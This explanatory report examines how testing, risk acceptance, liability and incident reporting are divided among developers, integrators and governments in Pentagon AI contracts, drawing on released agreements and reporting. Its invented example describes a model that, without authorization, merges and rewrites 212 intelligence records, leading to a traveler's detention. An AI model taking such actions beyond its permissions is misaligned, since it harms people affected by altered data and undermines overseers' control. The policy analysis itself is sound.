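# Who answers for safety when a frontier AI model is built under contract for a government

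## The parties, the kinds of contract and the four duties

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small number of companies train these models, mainly for commercial customers, though governments have recently become customers too. The best-documented government buyer is the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War. It signed prototype agreements with four AI companies in 2025. In May 2026, according to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, eight companies agreed to put their technology on its classified networks. They included OpenAI, Google, and cloud and hardware suppliers such as Oracle and Nvidia.

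Responsibility for the safety of a model built under a government contract consists of four duties: testing the model, accepting the risk that remains after testing, paying for harm, and reporting incidents. A contract can give all four to one party, divide them, or leave some out.

Up to three parties are involved. The developer is the company that trains or adapts the model and is paid for it. The government client is the agency that pays and decides what the model is for. Often there is also an integrator, a company that builds the developer's model into its own platform and sells the platform to the government. The best-known integrator is Palantir, whose Maven Smart System the US military uses for intelligence and targeting.

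### Four arrangements

What each party can do about safety depends heavily on who trained the model, who hosts it (runs it on computers they control) and who can see the requests it receives, its answers and any actions it takes.

| Arrangement | Who trains | Who hosts | Who can see the model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained from scratch on commission | Developer, to the client's specification | Client or developer, as they agree | Whoever hosts |
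| Government-specific version of a general model | Developer, which tunes a model it already has | Usually a secure government or cloud environment | Client; developer only if it has cleared staff or remote access |
| Commercial model on government networks | Developer, for the general market | Client, or a cloud company with security approval | Client; developer to a degree that varies by contract |
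| Model inside an integrator's platform | Developer; the integrator adds data, tools and instructions | Integrator or client | Integrator and client; the developer may see nothing |

A government that commissions a model from scratch has a say in choices that every other client inherits, such as which text goes into training and what the model learns to refuse. But the model may have no users outside the agency, whereas millions of ordinary users come across the faults in a general model. The Pentagon agreements released so far do not appear to take this form, since they start from models the companies already had.

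Government-specific versions are better documented. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes custom models for agencies working in classified environments that are better at handling intelligence documents and the languages important to those agencies. The models also "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Anthropic says they went through the same safety testing as its other models. This is somewhat reassuring, but tests designed for a general model may not cover how a tuned model is used in a classified setting, and only people with access to that setting can check.

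People disagree about how far such tuning should go. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) draws on documents from a freedom-of-information lawsuit, one of which defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security use with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon replied that the document was a draft and that the signed agreement has no such wording. A Justice Department lawyer had first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The wording is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, but not of what OpenAI agreed to.

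When a commercial model runs on government networks, the client usually reaches it through a secure portal. The Pentagon's portal for unclassified work is GenAI.mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini was first on the platform and that versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on August 31, 2026. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's highest grade for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The May 2026 agreements concern Levels 6 and 7, which are for classified data. A product can fall into more than one category. For example, ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil, is both a commercial product on a government platform and an adaptation for military users.

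Developers differ widely in how much control they keep once a model is on a government network. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, the trained refusals, filters, classifiers and monitoring that a developer runs around a model. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* also promises on-site engineers with security clearance and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it has no visibility into its models, and no means of shutting them down, once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a reason to stress this, since it was fighting a Pentagon decision to label it a supply chain risk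 on the theory that it might interfere with military operations. OpenAI had a reason to stress its control, because it was defending its deal against public criticism.

An integrator's platform puts the most distance between the developer and the people using the model. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon through Palantir, whose software ran Claude on classified networks, and also directly under its own prototype agreement. After Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on use, the Pentagon replaced Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, told reporters in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved to other models months before (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Swapping the model inside a platform gives users a system that may fail in quite different ways, and the integrator's experience with the old model is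 only a limited guide to the new one.

### Ordinary contracts and other transactions

Most US government purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR, which tells agencies how to choose suppliers and which clauses to put in their contracts. The FAR binds suppliers only through the contract. But if an agency leaves out a clause that the FAR requires, courts and other tribunals may read it into the contract anyway, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2015). An ordinary contract thus comes with minimum rules, even on points the parties forget to discuss. For example, a statute, the Contract Disputes Act, supplies a procedure for handling disputes.

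The 2025 Pentagon prototype agreements take a different form, the other transaction agreement, which is a contract outside the FAR. The law defines it mostly by exclusion, as something other than a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. NASA pioneered the form after a 1958 statute, and Congress later extended it to the Pentagon to attract companies that didn't want to deal with government paperwork. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) sorts these agreements into research, prototype and production types. If an agency awards a prototype agreement by competition and judges the prototype a success, it may go straight to production without inviting rival bids. The prototype stage may therefore be the agency's last chance to compare what different developers offer on safety.

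Nobody should take the form for a loose understanding. As Vadiee and Garland (2018), in *The Federal Government's "Other Transaction" Authority*, point out, these agreements are enforceable even though the statutes on cost accounting, pricing data and competition do not apply to them. The difference lies in what happens when the parties have written nothing:

- **Disputes.** The Contract Disputes Act does not apply, so no statutory procedure exists for settling a disagreement about the terms or the work. The parties have to write their own.
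- **Changes.** Under an ordinary contract the government can order changes on its own authority, and the contractor can claim payment for them. In an other transaction the parties must decide whether the government has that power, and whether the developer gets anything if the government uses it.
- **Ending the agreement.** Who may terminate, on what notice, and what either side then owes are all matters for negotiation.
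- **Damage.** Where the government takes ownership of physical property under an agreement, the department advises its negotiators to state who is liable for loss or damage resulting from its use. They need that advice because the form itself assigns no one.

Some rules still apply. The national industrial security rules cover classified information, contractors must protect sensitive unclassified data to a federal standard, and they cannot use certain suppliers. Pentagon programs that follow one of the department's regular acquisition pathways must also comply with that pathway's policies, whichever form of contract they use. These rules mostly protect secrets and supply chains, so they offer little help with a model that behaves badly without leaking secrets.

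Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that the guardrails in an other transaction are whatever the parties negotiated, and that an outsider who does not know which form of agreement applies cannot judge whether a safety promise is enforceable. She adds that the developer's rights may be in a separate commercial agreement with an integrator, so the developer's own agreement with the government may not determine how soldiers or analysts use the model. Ordinary contracts do not settle questions of AI safety either, since in Tillipman's view the whole procurement system is being used to answer questions it was not designed for, but they do have a known procedure for disputes.

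The Pentagon committed over $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal 2024, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. But the headline figure for an individual agreement can mislead. The procurement database HigherGov's entry for OpenAI's 2025 agreement, *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, includes the Pentagon's announcement of a $200 million award but shows just under $2 million committed at signing.

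### The four duties

Testing means running the model on tasks, before and after it enters service, to find out how and how often it fails. The developer knows how it trained the model and has the tools and staff to test it. The client has the classified material and knows the real tasks, and an integrator knows which databases and software the model will be able to access. Anthropic told the appeals court that the Pentagon can test the company's models before deploying them, which puts at least part of the duty on the client. But the 2025 agreements also had developers provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objected in that article that companies reporting on the risks of their own products have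 a conflict of interest.

Residual risk acceptance is a named official's signed decision to field a system despite the risks that remain after testing and fixes. Someone has to make this decision because no test removes every fault. A developer makes a comparable choice when it releases a model, and it can refuse to sell. But it cannot judge for an agency whether a mission justifies accepting one wrong answer in a thousand, because it has no authority over the mission and may not know what the mission is.

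Paying for harm means compensating whoever suffers the loss, whether the agency or a stranger. The parties to a contract can agree who bears a cost, but a stranger who sues has not signed it, so the law decides what the stranger can recover and from whom.

Reporting incidents requires being able to see how the model is used. A reportable incident is an event that a contract or law requires someone to report, such as the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or dangerous model behavior. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A company in that position cannot report an incident unless someone tells it what happened.

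The duties therefore require different things: technical skill, authority over the mission, money or legal exposure, and the ability to observe the system in use. In most of the four arrangements, no single party has all of these. Who holds which duty under the eight agreements of May 2026 is not public. In a July letter to the defense secretary, US senator Warren (2026) complained that the department had given Congress no meaningful detail on testing or safeguards, and asked for the full contracts.

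### An invented example

The following case is invented, including its dates and sums. It combines a government-specific model with an integrator's platform because the duties can most easily fall to different parties in that arrangement.

An intelligence agency pays a developer $40 million under a prototype other transaction agreement to tune the developer's general model on classified text and make it refuse less often. The agreement fixes a price, a delivery date and a target refusal rate, and it lets the agency use the model for any lawful purpose, regardless of the developer's usage policy. It does not cover tools that someone might later connect to the model, compensation for harm, or reporting misbehavior by the model. An integrator hosts the model under a separate, ordinary contract with the agency and a license from the developer.

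- **February 2, 2026.** The agency and the developer sign.
- **May 15.** The developer delivers the model and a test report to the agency's program office. In 3 of 400 trial runs on dummy files, the model edited files that it had instructions only to read. The developer records this in an appendix.
- **May 22.** The integrator sends the agency's computing office a list of the tools it will connect. One of them lets the model write to live intelligence records.
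- **May 29.** A senior agency official signs the residual risk acceptance after reading the main report, but neither the appendix nor the tool list.
- **June 1.** The integrator puts the model into service.
- **October 1.** An analyst asks the model to find duplicate records. It finds them, and without authorization it also merges and rewrites 212 records, changing the reliability ratings of several sources.
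- **October 5.** Border police in an allied country hold a traveler for two days on the strength of an altered record.
- **October 8.** Another analyst notices a rating that looks wrong.
- **October 9.** The integrator checks its logs, confirms that the model made the changes and tells the agency. Restoring the records costs the agency $3 million.
- **October 30.** The agency informs the developer.

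On June 1 the agency had both warnings, the appendix in one office and the tool list in another, but no one had read them together. The developer knew about the edits in testing but not that the model could now write to live records. The integrator knew about the write tool but had never seen the appendix. After October 1 the integrator had the logs, but only the developer could retrain the model. On October 30 the developer received a one-page summary without the logs.

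## What is known of the contracts governments have signed

Most of the contract text now public came out through a lawsuit The Intercept brought under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets anyone request government records. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, including later amendments, though officials had blacked out large parts. Outsiders otherwise rely on official announcements, spending records, passages that companies choose to publish, and the accounts of reporters with sources close to the deals. The passages companies publish are good evidence that those clauses exist but reveal little about the rest of the contract.

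### The 2025 prototype agreements

Each of the four agreements has a ceiling of $200 million, the most the government may spend, according to CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which made the awards. The Pentagon initially committed about a hundredth of that: $1,999,998 for Anthropic, according to the Department of War, and the same for Google, according to HigherGov. OpenAI's agreement started at the same figure. By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, and added to the list of work, but had raised the sum committed by only one dollar, according to HigherGov. Money for the extra work may come through another contract or may have been added since. On the public record, the Pentagon was getting considerable access to the companies' experts for very little money, which may have left it with little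 leverage to demand heavy duties in return.

The official notice for Anthropic's award describes it as a prototype other transaction agreement, and HigherGov lists the Google and OpenAI awards the same way. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* described the awards as indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, a kind of ordinary contract under which an agency places orders as it needs them, but the notice is better evidence. The legal form matters because the parties to an other transaction agreement have to rely mostly on what they wrote down, while the FAR's required clauses and the Contract Disputes Act would fill some of the gaps in an ordinary contract.

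The Pentagon's agreements with the four companies mainly cover developing prototypes and sharing information. The prototypes are meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", according to text quoted by The Intercept. All four agreements provide for sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies give feedback on the department's AI strategy and brief it on how well their models perform, how other organizations use them and where the technology is heading. Tasks specific to Google include briefings on how adversaries use AI and seminars on deploying AI responsibly. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations.

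Some of this could support proper safety testing, since a developer needs military test data to learn how its model handles military work, and the provision allows the Pentagon to share it. But the provision, as The Intercept quotes it, covers what the companies *could* receive and does not oblige the Pentagon to hand over any particular dataset. A general promise to brief the department on model performance is also much weaker than a promise to hand over every failed test.

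Risk forecasting is the task that sounds most like safety work. The stated reason for including it is that AI companies have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can help the department understand the dangers of the next models and so "avoid strategic surprise". Anthropic's announcement of its award described this work as helping defense experts anticipate and mitigate hostile uses of AI. Both descriptions mostly concern future models and misuse by other people. Such forecasts are useful to a defense ministry, but they are little help to an officer who wants to know how often the current model misreads satellite photographs. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objected to companies reporting on their own risks, also told The Intercept that AI companies' forecasts so far offer little evidence and favor risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race.

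It is also unclear what the Pentagon did to check the models before it made the awards. When DefenseScoop asked, a defense official said the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototype work, and declined to elaborate. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the official had missed an easy chance to say that the department would work with the companies on testing. In his view, confidence in a model has to come both from the companies sharing their internal test results and from the government being able to run its own tests.

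Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, since a government can do far more with a model if it holds the weights than if it only has access. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share them. The other three companies did not respond. Anthropic also planned to build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", which means continuing a model's training on the department's data. The passages made public so far do not settle who owns such a model, which combines the company's weights with the government's data, or who may keep a copy when the agreement ends. The agency may lose the ability to investigate an old failure if the developer keeps the model, and the developer may have to answer for a model it can no longer update if the agency keeps it.

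None of the passages quoted in The Intercept's reporting deals with compensation for harm, acceptance of residual risk or incident reports, though the agreements may still cover these matters. Less is known publicly about later versions, which added new deliverables whose descriptions the government blacked out, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

### OpenAI's "mission models"

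The best-known later version of OpenAI's agreement is a modification numbered P00003. OpenAI had offered custom models from the start, and The American Bazaar (2025) reported in June 2025 that it would provide them for national security "on a limited basis". The text of P00003 that The Intercept obtained requires OpenAI to deliver, among other things, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The released pages do not explain what those problem sets are. The disputed phrase, "minimal refusal rates", appears in the definition of a mission model.

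A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Lowering it can be harmless or dangerous, depending on which refusals disappear. A commercial model may refuse to summarize a captured bomb-making manual for an analyst, which makes nobody safer. But a model should refuse to help track a citizen without legal authority. The definition does not distinguish between these two kinds of refusal. It also does not quantify "minimal", so a developer could not easily show that it had delivered what the agency asked for. Khlaaf read the phrase as likely to mean "little or no safeguards", which is possible, but the phrase could also describe a model that had lost only its mistaken refusals.

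Whether OpenAI ever agreed to the phrase depends on which version of P00003 the two sides signed. The evidence that they signed this one is fairly strong on its face:

- The Intercept had asked for executed documents only and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the pages it received bears a draft marking.
- OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document on February 6, 2026, which records OpenAI's agreement that day to an expanded P00003.
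- The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that the text was the signed version.

A few hours after the confirmation, and after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer asked the publication to disregard the message because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. Days later the lawyer wrote that the text "was not the final version" and that the right document would follow, without giving a date. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in an interview that the released text might be a draft but that he was unsure what it was. He offered to provide a full account, then stopped answering questions.

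In OpenAI's denial, its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the language, OpenAI had rejected it, and the department had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Bliss's statement is narrower than Evans's, because it would be true even if a signed version had contained the phrase in early February and a later version had replaced that one.

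OpenAI's account is plausible because suppliers often strike out terms that agencies propose, and the lawyer's final position supports it. The February 6 signature shows that OpenAI accepted some version of P00003, but not which one. Both the company and the Pentagon have the signed text and could settle the dispute by releasing it, but neither had done so when The Intercept published its report.

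The two sides signed the next version on February 27, 2026, to cover use on classified networks. It keeps the heading about testing, evaluating and refining mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. So even if OpenAI is right about the phrase, its agreement still includes a task of testing and refining models made for national security work. This is the clearest sign of a duty to test in any of the released documents, and the duty falls on the developer. The task may be about performance rather than safety, since a company can test and refine how well a model finds tanks in images without checking how it responds to an unlawful order.

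In the same version, OpenAI also agreed to place engineers with the military. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. The government blacked out all of a section headed "System Oversight", which could contain monitoring rights, reporting duties or a procedure for shutting the model down, or only a statement that the government oversees its own systems. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents it received, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

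### The terms OpenAI has published

OpenAI published part of its February 27 agreement with the Pentagon the day after signing it. According to the company, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI also announced three red lines, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

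The contract wording is narrower than the red lines. It bars the model from independently directing weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control, the clause does not forbid the use. OpenAI says the technical arrangement closes this gap. Its models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. It also runs automatic filters that look for forbidden uses, and says it has not supplied models with their guardrails off. Much of the protection therefore depends on how the system is set up, which is even harder for outsiders to check than a contract clause.

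On March 2, after public criticism, OpenAI added wording that bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking people through personal data bought on the open market. OpenAI also said the department had assured it that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that the two sides had not yet formally signed the revision. Months later, OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects its red lines, but it did not release the full text. Tech Policy Press credited the company for publishing the extra terms but argued that the public would need more before it could trust the safeguards.

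The assurance about intelligence agencies covers only this agreement, and OpenAI has at least one other military contract. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million deal with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch that was active when OpenAI issued its March 2 statement. It was OpenAI's largest publicly recorded payment from the federal government, but the disclosure can be seen only by logging in to the government's procurement site. Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency, though Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, used to run both it and the NSA. A list of government AI deals compiled from press releases will probably miss some.

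Of the four duties, the published passages address little beyond testing. One sentence cites an existing Pentagon directive that requires rigorous "verification, validation, and testing" of any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. That covers weapons but not, for example, a model that drafts intelligence summaries. The sentence also does not specify who must do the testing. OpenAI has published nothing on who formally accepts the remaining risk, who compensates a victim, or whether its cleared engineers must report a failure they see. It does say that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, though how useful that remedy would be in practice is a separate question.

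### Google's terms and the agreements of May 2026

Google signed an agreement for classified use in late April 2026. The text is not public, and the quotations in circulation come from one news outlet, The Information. Axios confirmed through its own source that the agreement allows "all lawful use". CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, and Tom's Hardware both rely on The Information's report for the detailed wording, so they do not corroborate it.

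According to that report, the system "should not be used" under the agreement for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight. "Should not" is softer than the "shall not" in OpenAI's March text. The agreement also gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticized the deal for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google says publicly that it remains committed to keeping AI out of domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack human oversight.

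The most important reported term for the duty to test is Google's promise to adjust its safety settings on request. Google's tests of Gemini cover the model with the filters Google chose. Each time Google loosens a filter at the Pentagon's request, the Pentagon gets a slightly different system, which someone should test again. Google would know exactly what had changed and the Pentagon would know the purpose of the change, but the reported wording does not assign the new testing to either of them. It also leaves open how far Google would have to answer for harm resulting from a change it made on instruction.

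xAI had reached its own agreement on classified use in February 2026, and its terms are not public. For the eight agreements of May 1, the War Department's release gives a single term, that the technology is for "lawful operational use", and nothing on testing, risk, liability or incidents. Besides OpenAI, Google, Oracle and Nvidia, the companies are Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) could not establish whether all eight already had authorization to run on classified networks or whether some were still waiting for it. The Pentagon did not reply to its questions.

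The eight companies do different jobs. Emil Michael, the under secretary, told CNBC that the department wanted open-source models, proprietary models and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to avoid relying on one partner. A cloud company can reasonably take on duties about access, logging and security, but it may know little about how someone else's model behaves. The developer of an open-source model may know the model well but could do little to keep a promise to monitor it, because once the Pentagon has a copy of the weights, it can run and alter the model without the developer knowing. If all eight companies signed the same safety wording, it must fit some of them badly.

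In a July letter, Senator Warren asked the defense secretary whether the terms were identical, and if not, how they differed and why. She also asked whether OpenAI's wording in the May agreement was still that of February 28, how xAI's February terms compared, what tests the department runs to compare different companies' models on the same job, and why the Pentagon had picked Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. The letter set a deadline of July 20. The question about comparative tests may be the most useful for safety, because a department with several suppliers can learn things that no single developer can, such as whether one model invents sources twice as often as another. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that ordinary users can also compare the models' answers and start to see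 that the models do not all work alike. She added that the Pentagon still needs to train people against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily.

### National models

South Korea and India are paying for models built at home so that they depend less on foreign systems. In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage. It evaluates their models in rounds and drops the weaker teams. India's government gives selected developers subsidized computing power through its IndiaAI Mission, and it selected the first, the startup Sarvam AI, in 2025.

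These programs come closest to the first arrangement described earlier, a model trained from scratch on commission. But the ministry funds the model mostly for companies, universities and other agencies to use. Unlike the Pentagon, it has no mission of its own against which an official could weigh the remaining risk. Its role is between that of a client and a research funder, and research funders do not usually accept responsibility for what happens when others use the results.

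South Korea's ministry evaluates teams competitively and can stop supporting one whose model does badly. The Pentagon's released documents do not show a similar power. But a contest is designed to find the best model, and the best of five could still be unsafe to release, so a safety test needs a minimum standard that every entrant could fail.

Ownership of the weights largely determines who can act after release. A developer that keeps the weights and runs the model on its own servers can watch for misuse and repair faults, as it would with a commercial product. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and remove its refusals, and neither the developer nor the government can recall the copies. A government that pays for an open model therefore needs to settle, before the weights are published, who tests the model and who decides to release it. Afterwards, either party can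 only publish a better version and warn people about the old one.

### The public record on the four duties

The table below covers the American agreements with the four developers and the wider group of May 2026. "Not public" means that neither the government nor the companies have disclosed the term, which in some cases may not exist.

| Arrangement | Testing the model | Accepting the remaining risk | Paying for harm | Reporting incidents |
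|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype agreements: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Companies forecast risks and brief the Pentagon on model performance; the Pentagon says it will assess risks during the prototype work | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI modification P00003, February 2026 (text in dispute) | OpenAI tests, evaluates and refines "mission models" | Not public | Not public | Not public |
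| OpenAI classified-use agreement, February–March 2026 | OpenAI runs its own safety stack; the "mission models" task remains, with its text blacked out | Not public | Not public | Not public; "System Oversight" section blacked out |
| xAI classified-use agreement, February 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Google classified-use agreement, April 2026 (as reported) | Not public; Google adjusts safety settings on request | Google has no veto over lawful operational decisions; who signs for the risk is not public | Not public | Not public |
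| Agreements with eight companies, May 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

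## The view that the developer answers

When a contract leaves the four duties unassigned, the company that trained the model is an obvious candidate for all of them. Unlike an agency that reaches the model through a portal, the company chose the training data, holds the weights, employs the people who evaluate the model and can retrain it when something goes wrong.

An essayist in the magazine Noema wants to "Make AI companies pay for the harm they cause", since people take more risks when someone else bears the cost. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers cannot test a model before release, write up the results and then "wipe their hands of the serious risks that emerge". Sharkey, a law professor, was writing about AI products in general, not military contracts. But Anthropic supplied a key premise for the military case in its *Complaint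 for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon. There the company justifies its limits on military use by its "unique understanding of Claude's risks and limitations". Anthropic was not offering to pay for accidents, but a company that knows a model's weaknesses better than anyone else is well placed to correct them.

### The lowest-cost argument

Economists of accident law look for the rule that minimizes the combined cost of accidents and the precautions taken against them. Such a rule will not prevent every accident, because some precautions cost more than the harm they avert. They usually recommend putting the loss on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider" or "least cost avoider". A party that has to pay for accidents will buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

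For example, suppose the invented agency, whose model rewrote 212 intelligence records, has a 40% chance of such damage in a given year, and repairs would cost $3 million. The expected loss would be $1.2 million. The developer could cut the chance to 5% by retraining the model for $300,000. The agency could do the same by paying staff $900,000 to check every change the model makes.

| Who acts | Cost of precaution | Expected loss | Total |
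|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Agency checks every change | $900,000 | $150,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Developer retrains the model | $300,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 |

If the agency bears the loss and cannot make the developer act, it will hire the checkers, since $1.05 million is less than $1.2 million. If the developer bears the loss, it will retrain the model, which provides the same safety for a third of the price.

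The agency could also pay the developer $300,000 to retrain the model. If both sides knew the odds and could bargain easily, they would agree on the cheaper solution no matter who bore the loss. But the official who approved the model had not read the appendix that recorded the fault, and the traveler the border police held had no part in the bargaining. So the cost argument is strongest when the developer knows of a fault that the client does not, or when the harm falls on people outside the contract.

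The test is also attractive for AI in practice because nobody has to establish why the model merged the records. As a reviewer of Sharkey's longer article points out in the law journal Jotwell, the test concerns only how to reduce the cost of accidents, so the opacity of AI models matters less.

The argument does not always point to the developer, however. In the example, the integrator could have given the model read-only access for, say, $20,000 and brought the risk close to zero, a better result than any in the table. The Cato Institute similarly argues that a brokerage using a generic model is far better placed than the model's developer to prevent breaches of securities law, because the brokerage has a compliance department. The developer is clearly better placed to prevent other faults. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training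 data is more reliable when done in the model itself than when every downstream company builds its own overlapping safeguard.

Sharkey's main legal illustration also gives mixed support to the view that the developer answers. The US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer that sold a bare turbine could be responsible for failing to warn workers about asbestos gaskets that another company added later. It reasoned that the maker of a product often knows more about the dangers of the assembled whole than the maker of a part does. Sharkey compares the AI developer to the turbine maker. The comparison fits a model that a client fine-tunes for itself, but in a platform like Maven the model is closer to a part, and the integrator is the company that knows the assembled whole. Sharkey's fallback is that part makers can still be liable for a defective part, which would make the developer answerable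 for faults in the model but not for every use of it.

Even on its own economic reasoning, then, the argument does not support making the developer answer alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), following the economist Steven Shavell, warns that where several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that does not bear the cost of the harm will probably spend too little on prevention. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes making whoever controls each layer of an AI system liable for it. Under that rule, an agency could not take over the developer's responsibility for the trained model merely by signing a form naming it as the system's owner.

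### What developers have accepted

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov mentions safety testing but gives no results. The company's main public promise to account for risk is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework under which it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover "all publicly deployed models" and certain internal models that pose much greater risks than earlier ones. On an ordinary reading, Claude Gov fits neither group, because only agencies working in classified environments can use it. However, when Anthropic (2026) introduced the reports in February, it described them as covering "all our deployed models", which would include Claude Gov. The policy's text is the better guide to what the company must do, and it allows Anthropic to add other models voluntarily.

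Including Claude Gov in the Risk Reports might not reveal much. Anthropic may black out material to comply with national security restrictions or its contracts, though it promises to disclose that each redaction exists. The policy also concerns catastrophic risks, such as mass-casualty weapons or AI sabotage that makes a global disaster more likely. A model that changes the reliability ratings of a few intelligence sources falls well short of that. Anthropic does expect the danger of sabotage to extend eventually to systems inside governments, and it has an officer who reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. That review is the provision most likely to apply to government work, but the policy does not require the officer to publish the outcome. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they still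 rely largely on self-reporting.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, has a similar gap. It is for "mainline, general-access" models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialized models "don't fully fit" it. Claude Gov, which Anthropic built to refuse less, is an obvious candidate, though the passage does not name it.

Anthropic used to promise more about its choice of clients. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions to its usage rules for selected agencies, which then applied only to lower-risk models. In October 2024 the company also planned to vet partners who needed looser safeguards, considering how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their project was. Vetting clients is a real and inexpensive precaution, but it is hard to imagine a company applying it to the Pentagon, which now expects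 suppliers to accept any lawful use.

OpenAI has accepted responsibility differently, by insisting on running the safeguards itself. It gives three main reasons. It thinks usage policies alone are weak protection, and it accuses other labs of relying on them after reducing or removing technical guardrails. It wants to check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, which it does by running and updating its own filters. And it wants security-cleared safety researchers involved to improve the system over time. OpenAI also says it initially stayed out of classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

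This comes closer to the developer answering for safety than anything Anthropic has published about Claude Gov. But OpenAI's account is about preventing forbidden uses, and it contains no promise to publish test results for the models it supplies. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, published shortly before the deal, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. That is slightly at odds with OpenAI's statement that it will not remove "key technical safeguards", though the two accounts could both be true if the safeguards OpenAI lifted were not key.

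Google and xAI have publicly accepted less responsibility for safety. Google's reported promise on safety settings weighs against the view that the developer answers for it. A source told Axios that xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" at any level of classification, and xAI did not respond to requests for comment. Neither position is a promise that the company's published safety commitments will still apply when its model runs on a classified network.

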